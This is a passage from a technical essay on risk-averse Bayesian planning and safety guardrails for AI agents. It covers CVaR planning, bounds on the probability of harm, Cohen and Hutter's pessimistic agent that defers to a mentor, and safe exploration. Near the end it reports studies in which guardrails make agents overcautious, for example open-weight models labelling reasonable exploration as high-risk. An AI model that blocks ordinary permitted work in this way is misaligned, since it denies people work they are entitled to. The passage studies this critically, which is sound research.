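Rigter and colleagues explain their objective with an imaginary adversary who tries to make the agent do badly. The adversary may multiply the prior probability of each model M by a factor d(M), and the probability of each transition within a model by a factor x. All probabilities must still add up to 1, and for every model and every possible history of H steps,

d(M) × x₁ × x₂ × … × x_H ≤ 1/α

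The CVaR of a policy is provably its expected reward under the worst choice of these factors. With α = 5%, the factors can multiply to at most 20. For a single lift with grip B, the adversary can make the bad model ten times as likely and drops within that model twice as likely. Over 100 lifts, its best choice is to apply nearly the whole factor of 20 to the prior, which makes the bad model certain. With grip A there is only one model, so the adversary can only make bad outcomes within that model more likely.

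Choosing factors separately for every possible model is impossible if there are infinitely many models. Rigter and colleagues therefore turn the problem into a game on the Bayes-adaptive process, whose transition probabilities already average over the posterior. The state now includes a number y, which starts at α. After each of the agent's actions, the adversary multiplies the probabilities of the next states by factors of at most 1/y. If a transition with factor x occurs, y becomes y × x. For example, if y starts at 5% and a transition occurs that the adversary made four times as likely, y rises to 20%, and the adversary can multiply the next probabilities by at most 5. Changing the averaged probabilities in this way has the same effect as changing both the prior and the models.

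The algorithm, Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RA-BAMCP), searches a tree of possible futures. It tends to explore the actions that look best at the agent's turns, and the factors that look worst for the agent at the adversary's turns. The adversary chooses from a continuous range of factors, so the search begins with a few and adds more as it revisits the same point in the tree. It picks each new factor by fitting a Gaussian process to the results of those it has already tried. In the experiments, the planner ran 100,000 simulations before the first action and 25,000 before each later one.

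The search can't use BAMCP's shortcut of sampling one model per simulation, because the adversary's options depend on the averaged transition probabilities. The planner instead has to compute the posterior at each new node in the tree. This rules out complicated priors, a limitation that Rigter and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested RA-BAMCP on two problems. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet up to 10 in each of six rounds. It doesn't know its chance of winning a round, but its prior is a Beta(10/11, 1/11) distribution, under which the game is probably very favourable and possibly hopeless. In the second problem, a car has to reach a destination over four types of road, and the agent is unsure how long each type takes. The car earns 80 points for arriving and loses points for time. The table gives the average result in the worst 3% and the worst 20% of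 2,000 runs, with each cautious method set to the level in the column:

| Method | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, worst 20% | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Dynamic programming on the Bayes-adaptive process | 10.00 | 20.77 | not feasible | not feasible |
| CVaR planning in the mean model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
| Gradual improvement of a parametrised policy | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
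| BAMCP (maximises the average) | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

RA-BAMCP has the best score in only one of the four columns but is close to the best in the others. Every other method either does badly in at least one column or takes far longer. Dynamic programming needed 8,620 seconds for the betting game, compared with 18 to 79 seconds per run for RA-BAMCP. The differences between the cautious methods in the second column are within the margin of error, since the standard errors there are about 1.

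The mean model fails in the first column for the same reason it failed at the gate. Under the mean model, the chance of losing all six rounds is less than one in a million, but under the agent's belief it is 1.9%.

Caution lowered the average return. At the 3% level, RA-BAMCP almost always ended the betting game with the 10 units it started with, while BAMCP averaged 59. In the driving task, RA-BAMCP averaged 30 points and BAMCP averaged 50. Rigter and colleagues drew the true environment from the agent's prior in every run, so their results, like those for the percentile method, show how the rule performs when the agent's prior is correct.

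### Which rules a planner can compute

Each rule in this family turns the distribution of V(M, π) over models into a single number, by taking its mean, a percentile, the CVaR or the minimum. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) study rules that depend only on the distribution of values and never rate a policy lower for doing better in every model. They prove that the worst case, the best case and the average are the only such rules that let a planner work backwards from later states.

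Even finding the policy that is best on average across the possible models is NP-hard if one unknown model stays fixed throughout, as it does for planks that are either dry or greasy. The problem becomes easy if the environment draws a new model from the belief at every step, but this is the same as planning in the mean model, which gave the wrong risk for the bridge and the gate.

Benyamine and colleagues list the ways around this problem. A planner can add information to the state, as Rigter and colleagues do with y. It can improve a policy through small changes instead of working backwards, but it may stop at a policy that is better than similar ones and not the best overall. It can also reapply the risk measure at every step, as Lobo and colleagues do with percentiles, but then it no longer optimises the percentile of the total.

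*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR at every step while the agent is still learning, and estimates it from models drawn from the posterior. These estimates are biased. For example, if the robot draws ten models of grip B, there is a 60% chance that none is the bad one, in which case the estimated CVaR is 0.1% instead of 38.1%. More draws reduce the bias but take more computation. According to the paper, they can also make the agent explore too little, because some of its exploration comes from the randomness of the draws.

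### Caution about the belief itself

CVaR and percentiles are calculated from the posterior weights, with no allowance for those weights being wrong. If the bad model of grip B should have a weight of 20% but the robot gives it 5%, the robot calculates grip B's CVaR over the worst 10% of models as 19.1% instead of 38.1%. Some recent work therefore combines Gilboa and Schmeidler's idea with CVaR.

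Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, do this for classifiers, which assign probabilities to the possible answers for an input. They keep every probability distribution p that explains the training examples near the input at least a fraction α as well as the best-fitting distribution does. If there are 20 similar examples, none of them harmful, and α is 5%, the set includes every probability of harm up to 13.9%, the same figure as the confidence bound after 20 safe trials. With few similar examples, as for an unfamiliar input, the set becomes very wide. The classifier then chooses the prediction p that minimises

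max over q in the set of E_q[max(loss(p) − v, 0)]

The threshold v removes small losses from the calculation, so that only the tail counts. At α = 1, the set shrinks to the best-fitting distribution and the rule is ordinary CVaR. If the tail covers all outcomes, the rule is Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Löhr and colleagues report that the method avoids catastrophic decisions while reducing average performance only slightly, in tests on classification, data that differ from the training data, and reinforcement learning. "Near" means close in a trained network's internal representation, so the method depends on that network placing unfamiliar inputs far from familiar ones.

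*Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) bounds a learning agent's regret, the reward it gives up compared with the best policy. The bound applies to the average regret in the worst share of cases, under the least favourable prior. The learning algorithm UCBVI-BF already has a high-probability guarantee that holds everywhere in the class of environments considered, so averaging the guarantee over any prior doesn't weaken it. The resulting bound doesn't require the agent to have the right prior, but it does assume that the true environment belongs to the class.

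## Upper bounds on the true risk when the true model is unknown

The mean, the percentile and CVaR all describe what the agent believes, so they can't guarantee that an action's true risk, meaning its risk under the true model M*, stays below a limit such as 5%. Bengio and colleagues derive upper bounds on the true risk that the agent can compute from its posterior. These bounds hold as long as the agent's list of models includes M* and the agent gave it enough prior weight.

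Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' risk estimates, the others can outweigh the member who is right. The highest estimate is never below the correct one, but on a large committee somebody will object to every proposal, so there has to be a rule for whom to ignore. Bengio and colleagues ignore theories whose posterior weight falls below a threshold, which their proofs establish.

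Here ρ(M, a) is the probability that a proposed action a causes harm in the current situation if M is the true model.

### Independent observations

If the observations are independent draws from the true environment, the weight of M* approaches 1 under the conditions given earlier. After some number of observations, N, the true model therefore has the largest weight and keeps it. The bound for this case uses the model M̃ that has the largest product of weight and risk:

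P(M | D) × ρ(M, a)

After N observations, the true risk can't be higher than the risk under M̃, because

P(M* | D) × ρ(M̃, a) ≥ P(M̃ | D) × ρ(M̃, a) ≥ P(M* | D) × ρ(M*, a)

The left inequality holds because M* has the largest weight, and the right one holds because M̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(M* | D) gives ρ(M̃, a) ≥ ρ(M*, a).

The agent doesn't know N, however, and the bound can fail before that point. Suppose the planks are greasy, but the robot gives dry planks a weight of 90% and greasy planks 10%. At the start, the products are 0.009 for dry and 0.02 for greasy, so the robot uses the greasy model and gets a correct bound of 20%. If it then watches four other robots cross safely, which happens 41% of the time on greasy planks, the products become 0.0095 and 0.0090. The robot switches to the dry model and reports a bound of 1%. More observations will eventually correct the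 bound.

An agent's observations are also seldom independent. Bengio and colleagues therefore derive another bound, which holds from the first observation and doesn't need independence.

### How far the true model's weight can fall

Without independence, the weight of the true model may never approach 1. It is unlikely to fall very far, though, and the proof works with its inverse:

W = 1 / P(M* | D)

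Let P_M*(z) be the true probability of the next observation z, given everything so far, and let P̄(z) be the agent's own prediction, averaged over its models. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of M* by P_M*(z) / P̄(z), so it multiplies W by the inverse of that ratio. The average new value of W in the true environment is

E[W_new] = Σ P_M*(z) × W × P̄(z) / P_M*(z) = W × Σ P̄(z) ≤ W

The sums run over the observations possible in the true environment. The probabilities the agent assigns to these observations add up to at most 1, so W is a supermartingale, meaning that it does not increase on average.

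For the robot at a greasy bridge, W starts at 1/0.1 = 10. After it watches one crossing, there are two possibilities:

| What the robot sees | Probability on greasy planks | New weight of the greasy model | New W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe crossing | 80% | 8.2% | 12.14 |
| A fall | 20% | 69.0% | 1.45 |

The average is 0.8 × 12.14 + 0.2 × 1.45 = 10, exactly where it started.

To get from this average to a guarantee, Bengio and colleagues use an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, and they explain it with a share price. Suppose W is the price of a share. You buy one for 10 and sell it if the price ever reaches 200. If that happened more than 5% of the time, you would make more than 10 on average, which is impossible with a price that doesn't rise on average. The probability that W ever reaches some level λ is therefore at most its starting value divided by λ. Setting λ to 1 / (δ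 × P(M*)), where P(M*) is the prior weight of the true model, gives the central result:

With probability at least 1 − δ, P(M* | D) never falls below δ × P(M*).

In the example, a factor of 200 corresponds to a weight of 0.5%. If the planks are greasy, there is at least a 95% probability that the greasy model's weight will never drop below that. It drops lower only if the first 15 crossings are all safe, which has a probability of 3.5% on greasy planks.

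Bengio and colleagues show that no better general result is possible, using two models whose predictions differ only for the first observation. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 1% and gives a lamp a 5% chance of lighting up, while the false model gives it a 100% chance. If the lamp lights up, the true model's weight drops to 0.0505%, just above 5% of 1%. It stays there because the two models make the same predictions about everything that follows.

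### The worst case over a set of plausible models

Given this minimum weight, a simple bound follows almost at once. If the weight of M* is at least δ × P(M*), then

ρ(M*, a) ≤ P(M* | D) × ρ(M*, a) / (δ × P(M*)) ≤ max over M of P(M | D) × ρ(M, a) / (δ × P(M*))

Dividing by such a small number often makes the result useless. Suppose an agent has three models with these weights:

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
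|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The risk given belief is the sum of the last column, 0.0087. If the three models have equal prior weights and the designer chooses δ = 5%, the simple bound is 0.006 / (0.05 × 1/3) = 0.36. If the true model has a prior weight of 10% instead, the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

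For the stronger bound, the agent discards improbable models and takes the plain maximum of the risk over the rest. A model stays if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all more probable models, the same rule that kept both readings of the parcel camera's log. Model 1 is the most probable, so it always stays. Model 2 has a share of 0.09 / 0.99, or 9.1%, and model 3 has a share of 0.01 / 1, or 1%. At α = 0.05 the agent keeps models 1 and 2, so the bound is 0.02. At α = 0.005 it keeps all three, and the bound is 0.6.

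If α is below δ × P(M*), the true model is in this set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Its weight stays at or above δ × P(M*), and the combined weight in the comparison can't exceed 1. While M* is in the set, the highest risk in the set is at least the true risk:

ρ(M*, a) ≤ max over M in the set of ρ(M, a)

The set is always finite, even if the agent's list of models is infinite, because each model after the first multiplies the set's combined weight by at least 1 / (1 − α), and that weight can't exceed 1. If the most probable model has a weight of 0.90, the set contains at most three models at α = 0.05 and at most 22 at α = 0.005.

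The guarantee depends only on whether M* is in the set, so it holds at all times and for every action the agent might consider. A planner can therefore search through thousands of actions without reintroducing the optimizer's curse.

### Choosing α

The value of α determines both how high the bound is and how often it may fail. Rearranging α < δ × P(M*) gives a failure probability of about α / P(M*). If the three models started with equal weights, P(M*) is 1/3 whichever of them is true:

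| α | Models in the set | Bound on the risk | Highest probability that the guarantee ever fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.005 | 1, 2 and 3 | 60% | 1.5% |

If the true model had a prior weight of only 4%, the 15% in the middle row would become 125%, so α = 0.05 would give no guarantee.

These failure probabilities apply to each environment separately, as with a confidence bound, whereas the robot's 90% credible bound of 1% was wrong on every greasy bridge. With α just under 0.5%, the robot's bound on a new bridge is 20% and stays there until it has seen at least 15 safe crossings. On a greasy bridge, this bound is correct at all times with probability at least 95%. The drawback is that the robot overestimates the risk on dry bridges by a factor of 20 for at least the first 15 crossings.

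In practice, the designer doesn't know P(M*), because that would mean knowing which model is true. If the list of models is finite, the designer can use the smallest prior weight in its place. Because the weights must add up to 1, an infinite list has no smallest weight, and no single α works for every model. A given α protects the agent only in environments whose models had a prior weight above α/δ. The theorem also requires the set of models to be countable, so it doesn't directly cover a robot with a Beta distribution over its slip rate.

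### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails based on these bounds in a small game played on a bandit, a machine with ten arms that pay out different amounts. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and the agent can see them. A hidden list marks some features as valuable. An arm's average payoff is the number of valuable features it has, and each pull adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists and updates these weights after each pull. It chooses arms at random but favors those with a higher expected payoff.

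If a payoff exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average payoff expected of the best arm. Pulling an arm whose average payoff equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time, compared with 2.3% of the time for an arm whose average is two points lower. The agent's preference for high payoffs therefore leads it towards the dangerous arms. The design imitates cases where maximising what a user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

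A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated risk is above a limit C, and the episode ends if it forbids all of them. The four guardrails differ in the estimate they use. Over 10,000 episodes, they performed as follows:

| Risk estimate | Small C | Larger C, up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True risk (the "cheating" guardrail) | Almost no deaths | Many deaths at C = 0.1 |
| Risk given belief | No deaths | Frequent deaths, generally less reward than with the true risk |
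| Model with the largest weight × risk | Few deaths, little reward | Few deaths, little reward |
| Worst case over the set, α near 0 | Few deaths, little reward | Few deaths, little reward |
| Worst case over the set, α near 1 | Frequent deaths | Frequent deaths; at C = 0.1 they start to reduce the reward |

Even the guardrail that uses the true risk lets the agent die often at C = 0.1, because a limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk over an episode. Twenty-five pulls with a risk of 10% each would end in an explosion 93% of the time. A designer who wants at most a 5% risk per episode would have to set C to about 0.002.

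At intermediate values of α, the worst-case guardrail performed much like the one that uses the risk given belief (the plain average), sometimes doing better on both reward and deaths and sometimes worse on both. So the experiment doesn't show that the bound makes a better guardrail than the average. The experiment also wasn't a hard test for the average, because the hidden list came from the agent's own prior in every episode. The bound is meant for environments where the prior is misleading.

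In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues compared the worst-case estimate with the true risk for an agent that pulled arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. At large α, the estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, mostly because of the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the estimate at large α was usually too low, so a guardrail with a good overall record can still fail on the arms it is meant to block.

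This doesn't contradict the theorem. With 1,024 equally likely lists, the true one has a prior weight of about 0.1%, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 1 in 20,000. At any α above about 1 in 1,000, the theorem gives no guarantee. In this game, any α small enough for a guarantee makes the guardrail forbid nearly everything.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The bounds assume that every model assigns a probability to harm, so someone has to define harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) avoids the need for a definition with an agent that is wary of anything that has never happened before.

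Their agent collects rewards between 0 and 1 and has a countable list of environment models, which may depend on the whole history and not just the present state. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined weight exceeds a level β, then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. If three models have weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, a β of 0.95 includes the first two and a β of 0.995 includes all three.

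This makes the agent avoid new events. Suppose the robot has never stepped on ice, and the models the agent considers include M_E, which is identical to the true model M* except that all rewards stop forever once the robot steps on ice. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so data gathered before then can't change their relative odds. Stepping on ice therefore has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent will choose any action with a better worst case. The same argument applies to any event for which the agent considers such a model, even if the designer has never thought of the event or couldn't describe it.

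The twin stays under consideration as long as its weight is above 1 − β. Cohen and Hutter apply the same share-price argument to the weight of M*, and the twin's weight is a fixed multiple of that. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is therefore at most

(1 − β) / P(M_E)

where P(M_E) is the twin's prior weight. This has the same form as the failure probability α / P(M*). If the twin starts with a weight of 1 in 10,000 and the designer will accept a 5% chance of failure, β must be at least 0.999995. A prior that prefers simple models gives less weight to the twin of an event that is complicated to describe, so the protection is weaker for complicated harms. It doesn't cover harms that have already happened.

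An agent like this would never try anything new, so a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, sometimes chooses an action for it. To decide when to ask, the agent draws one environment model and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's worst case is 0.5 and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15% of the time. It always defers if its worst-case reward is zero.

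If the mentor steps on ice and the rewards continue, this refutes the model in which stepping on ice ends the rewards, and the agent may then step on ice too. The mentor thus decides which new things happen. If the mentor would never cause a particular catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it either. The mentor doesn't need to recognise danger in the agent's plans, which Cohen and Hutter consider an advantage over methods in which a supervisor steps in, because a supervisor may not realise that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster.

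Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero and that the agent's policy eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor's. The agent can even outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β. But as β approaches 1, the agent becomes very unlikely to ever do something the mentor would never do, provided that checking for such actions isn't too complex for the models on its list.

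These performance results hold only in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter give no number of steps after which the agent can manage alone. They explain that in environments this general, where some mistakes are irreversible, nobody can bound the reward an agent will lose while it learns. In a blog post also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen added that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that it was unclear how useful the agent would be at the level of pessimism that safety requires.

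### A true model with enough weight

Both results require the true model to be on the list. For the robot whose two models of wind and planks are both wrong, a set with α = 0.001 typically contains only model A after 1,000 crossings, and the supposed upper bound is a thousandth of the true risk.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique on an AI safety forum, argues that the whole guarantee depends on this assumption. If the true model is missing from the agent's models, the theorem has no approximate version that still applies. To check that it is present, the designer would have to show that the agent's models describe the world well enough wherever harm is possible. The critique calls this circular, because a designer who could do that would already have most of what the bound was meant to provide. It still considers the bound a precise and honest first step, and notes that Bengio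 and colleagues state the condition openly.

The proof requires slightly less than the critique suggests, although the circularity is real. It also works for any model on the list that rates the action at least as dangerous as it really is and always gives the data at least a fraction c of their true probability, provided that α is below δ × c times that model's prior weight. A model that is wrong about something common can replace the true model only briefly, because c shrinks as data accumulate. For Model B, which is right about planks and wrong about the wind, c is typically about 13% after 100 crossings and about one in 700 million after 1,000.

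The obvious remedy is to list more models, so that the true one is more likely to be included. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, a post about the paper, Bengio describes the results as "assuming a sufficiently broad prior". Cohen and Hutter suggest listing all environments that a computer program could simulate, which would make it harmless to assume that the true model is on the list. But every model added to the list lowers the weight of the others. If the prior halves a model's weight for each bit of its description, a true model that takes 100 bits, about as much as twelve typed characters, starts with a weight of around 10⁻³⁰. A 95% guarantee then requires an even smaller α, and a set that includes models this improbable will usually include one that predicts disaster.

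Data can ease this problem. Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor choose the first actions and using the resulting posterior, in which the true model may have a large weight, as the new prior. This helps only where models make different predictions, so the ratio of the weights of M_E and M* stays the same however long the mentor acts, unless the mentor causes the event.

### Computing the set and living with it

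The theorems also take the posterior as given. The paper's title calls the source of the posterior an oracle. When introducing the work of Bengio and colleagues on a forum, a co-author raised the objection that building this oracle is the hard part, and agreed with it. The co-author described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. Cohen and Hutter likewise call their agent an idealisation, which is tractable only if its list of models is very simple.

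Finding the worst plausible model is harder than estimating an average. A model at the edge of the set has a weight of about α, so an agent that draws models from its posterior needs about 3/α draws to have a 95% chance of drawing it. That is 600 draws at α = 0.005, but about 60,000 at the α needed for a 95% guarantee in the bandit game. If the agent misses the model, its bound may be too low, and it will have no sign of the error. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to produce the posterior and to search for cautious models. They also hope for bounds that need only partial explanations, such as the stories people tell about what could go wrong, because a complete model of the world would be too large to handle. They leave open how to correct for the networks' errors.

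Even when computed exactly, the bound may be too cautious to be useful. In the three-model example, the risk given belief is below 1%, but at α = 0.005 a model with a weight of 1% raises the bound to 60%. A guardrail with a risk limit of 5% would forbid the action. That may be right if the action could kill someone but excessive if it could only scratch a parcel, and the theorem doesn't account for this difference in severity. Bengio and colleagues don't prove a limit on how far the bound can exceed the true risk, and the mentor they suggest as a remedy comes from Cohen and Hutter's work.

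### Work since 2020

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, Cohen (2023) took up the computational problem and developed a faster Gaussian process that clearly outperforms comparably fast methods on standard regression tests. Cohen presents pessimism about well-measured epistemic uncertainty as a viable path to safe agents. A pessimistic agent needs a good estimate of that uncertainty, but accuracy on regression tests doesn't establish that the estimate covers rare harms.

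Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, study a neural network trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior, and state their safety guarantee relative to that posterior instead of the true environment. In the terms used here, the guarantee concerns the risk given belief. The paper treats whether there are enough data for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards as a separate question. Stating the guarantee this way avoids assuming that the true model has a known prior weight, but gives up the link to the true risk that the earlier bounds provided. Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that exact posteriors are intractable and data finite by saying that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit, and that the system should leave conservative margins and decline to answer when it is very uncertain.

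Their guardrail also measures risk differently, by comparing the log-odds of harm if the system answers with the log-odds if it declines. If the probability of harm is 2% with an answer and 1.9% without one, the difference is small and the system can answer, although a fixed limit of 1% would have blocked it. This removes overcaution caused by danger that exists whatever the system does.

Some developers have built guardrails that predict the consequences of an action without computing a posterior over models. To protect agents that operate a computer, *SafePred* (2026) uses a language model to predict where an action would lead. With strong commercial models, the agent followed safety rules more often and completed more tasks. Open-weight models without extra training often classified reasonable exploration as high risk because they lacked knowledge about the consequences of actions. This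 overcaution came from a single model's poor predictions, whereas the guardrail in the bandit game was overcautious because it took the worst case over many models.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) finds that giving such predictions more influence over an agent doesn't steadily improve its safety. Letting them constrain the agent's actions can provide useful protection, but the benefit varies between models and environments. The constraints can also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes, and they require much more computation. The theorems don't cover these guardrails, because the predicted risk isn't guaranteed to be at least as high as the true risk.

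## Exploring safely while the model is still uncertain

A guardrail that forbids risky actions can also forbid the only actions that would show how risky they are. Suppose a robot has a flat prior over a bridge's slip rate and may take a step only if the step's risk given belief is at most 5%. It estimates a 50% risk for the first step, so it stays on the bank. Eighteen safe steps would lower the estimate to 5%, but the limit prevents the robot from taking the first one. It therefore never learns the slip rate, even if that rate is only one in a thousand steps.

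Overestimates of risk last longer than underestimates. A robot that underestimates the risk of a crossing will attempt it, and its falls will correct the estimate. After a while, a cautious agent's remaining errors are therefore mostly overestimates. To correct them, the designer has to accept some harm or find a way to get the information without it.

Most exploration algorithms give the agent a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Their guarantees hold only if the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored enough. A novice helicopter pilot barely lifts off, lands again and repeats this a few times, staying low enough that switching off the engine is always safe. Skiers avoid slopes that end in a valley without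 a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel wanted an algorithm that would show this kind of caution without anyone programming it in.

### Keeping a way home

Their robot leaves its home state under an outbound policy, and at some random time T somebody calls it back. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy, π_r, such that

E[h(M, S_T, π_r) | D] ≥ δ

Here S_T is the robot's state when it is called home, and h is the probability that it gets home from there in model M. The average is over the possible models, the time of the call and the outcomes of the outbound trip. A δ-safe policy keeps the risk of being stranded, given the robot's belief, at or below 1 − δ. In the simulations, the trip continues after each step with a fixed probability. When that probability is 99.9%, the call comes after 1,000 steps on average.

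Checking whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, and the proof shows why. Suppose the way home passes several rows of three gates, and the robot has to go through one gate in each row. If it picks a closed gate, it is stuck. Hidden switches control the gates, and each switch is up or down with equal probability. A single switch can control gates in several rows:

| Row | Gate 1 opens if | Gate 2 opens if | Gate 3 opens if |
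|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is up | B is up | C is down |
| 2 | A is down | C is up | D is up |
| 3 | B is down | C is down | D is down |

If some setting of the switches opens at least one gate in every row, the robot can plan a route through those gates and has some chance of getting home. Otherwise, its chance is zero. Deciding whether such a setting exists is an NP-hard problem called 3SAT, and 30 switches already have over a billion settings. A planner that could quickly decide whether δ-safe policies exist, for any belief and any δ, could also solve 3SAT quickly. The problem is hard because gates share switches. If every gate had its own switch, the robot would get through each row half the time, whichever gate it chose.

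Moldovan and Abbeel therefore settle for a lower bound on the chance of getting home. They plan in the mean model and, to make up for the covariance it leaves out, subtract from the value of each action the size of the penalty

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P_M(s′ | s, a) − E[P_M(s′ | s, a)])]

where the sum runs over the possible next states. The penalty assumes the worst possible covariance. In models that make a next state less likely than average, it treats getting home from that state as certain, and in models that make it more likely, as impossible. The real covariance can't be worse than that, so the bound never exceeds the real chance under the belief.

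For example, suppose the robot can only get home by climbing a ledge, and it assigns 80% probability to a model in which it always manages this and 20% to one in which it never does. The penalty is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32. If v is the lower bound on its chance of getting home, then

v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v

The last term represents another attempt after a failure. The solution is v = 0.6, whereas the mean model without the penalty would give v = 1. The correct value is 0.8, so the method estimates the risk of being stranded at 40%, twice the true risk of 20%. Half the penalty would have given exactly 0.8, and Moldovan and Abbeel report that in practice their correction was twice as large as necessary.

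The planner first finds the return policy with the highest lower bound from every state. It then finds the outbound policy that collects the largest exploration bonus while keeping its own lower bound at or above δ. Linear programming can solve both problems efficiently. The best outbound policy often chooses randomly between actions, which sometimes made the robot wander. Moldovan and Abbeel fixed this by taking the safest of those actions.

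### Exploring more by being careful

In the first experiment, a robot explored a grid whose squares had heights from 1 to 5. It could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of the squares around it. It earned a bonus for uncovering new squares. The explorer without a safety requirement dropped into pits and got stuck. The safe explorer avoided a descent while it could see no way back, and took it later, after seeing more of the map. In random grids, it uncovered a larger share of the squares than explorers without the requirement, because it could keep exploring for longer.

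The same thing happened in the simulation on Mars. The rover's prior came from satellite measurements. It could also measure the height of the ground ahead, with an error of about a millimetre for every metre of distance, and so learn about a crater before driving into it. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell (in units of entropy) over 15,000 steps:

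| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

A requirement of 100% was impossible to meet, since any measured slope might be slightly too steep. The rover learned more than twice as much with a 98% requirement as with none, but it learned most at 70%. The table doesn't show how careful a rover should be, because that depends on what the rover is worth compared with the map.

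The percentages are also weaker guarantees than they seem. They are probabilities under the rover's belief, which treats the heights of neighbouring squares as independent, and the real terrain may not match that. The algorithm replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as home each time, so the 2% allowance applies to each plan rather than to the whole expedition. Ten plans that each used the full allowance would leave the rover with an 82% chance of retracing its route.

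### Limiting the risk of the next few steps

Planning a way home across a whole map after every step takes several seconds. Mitta and colleagues look only a few steps ahead. Their agent can see which states within a certain distance are unsafe, and it computes the probability of entering one of them within the next m steps. Writing Rₙ for the estimated risk over n steps, the calculation is

R₀(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 otherwise

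Rₙ₊₁(s, a) = Σ E[P_M(s′ | s, a) | D] × Rₙ(s′)

Rₙ(s) = min over a of Rₙ(s, a)

with the risk of an unsafe state fixed at 1 throughout. The minimum in the last line reflects the assumption that the agent will go on to choose whatever it believes to be safest. The recursion uses posterior means, so it computes the risk in the mean model. Over two or three steps this does little harm, because the agent keeps separate counts for every state and action, and few paths that short use the same one twice.

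Take a robot that has to cross two planks and has a Beta(1, 12) belief about the slip rate of each. The mean slip rate is 7.7%, and the risk of the crossing is 1 − (12/13)², or 14.8%. To find out how sure the agent can be of this figure, Mitta and colleagues approximate the risk by a straight line around the posterior means, which is a first-order Taylor expansion. The variance is then

Var[ρ(M, π) | D] ≈ Σ (∂ρ/∂p_j)(∂ρ/∂p_k) Cov[p_j, p_k]

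where the p's are the unknown transition probabilities. Only probabilities that belong to the same state and action have a covariance other than zero. In the example, raising either plank's slip rate by one percentage point raises the risk by 12/13 of a point, so the variance is 2 × (12/13)² × 0.0051 = 0.0086. The standard deviation is 9.3%, and an exact calculation gives the same figure to one decimal place.

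Cantelli's inequality turns the mean and the standard deviation into an upper bound that holds with a confidence of at least C under the belief:

bound = mean + standard deviation × √(C / (1 − C))

With C = 90%, the square root is 3, so the bound for the two planks is 42.7%. The true 90% credible bound is 27.7%. Cantelli's inequality gives a higher figure because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance.

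The agent then allows only actions whose bound is below a limit set by the designer, and among these it prefers the ones with the highest expected reward, as estimated by a separate learner. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk, however high that risk is. The required confidence C starts high and falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so it eventually judges actions there by their mean risk alone. But C depends on how often the agent has visited the state, not on how often it has tried the action. After a hundred visits to the same square, the agent may try an action there for the first time if the action's mean risk is below the limit.

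Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk, and that their variance formula correctly describes the error, if the agent tries every action in every reachable state infinitely often. An agent that filters out dangerous actions will not do that, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that the estimate will improve for the actions it keeps rejecting.

### An accurate prior and more falls

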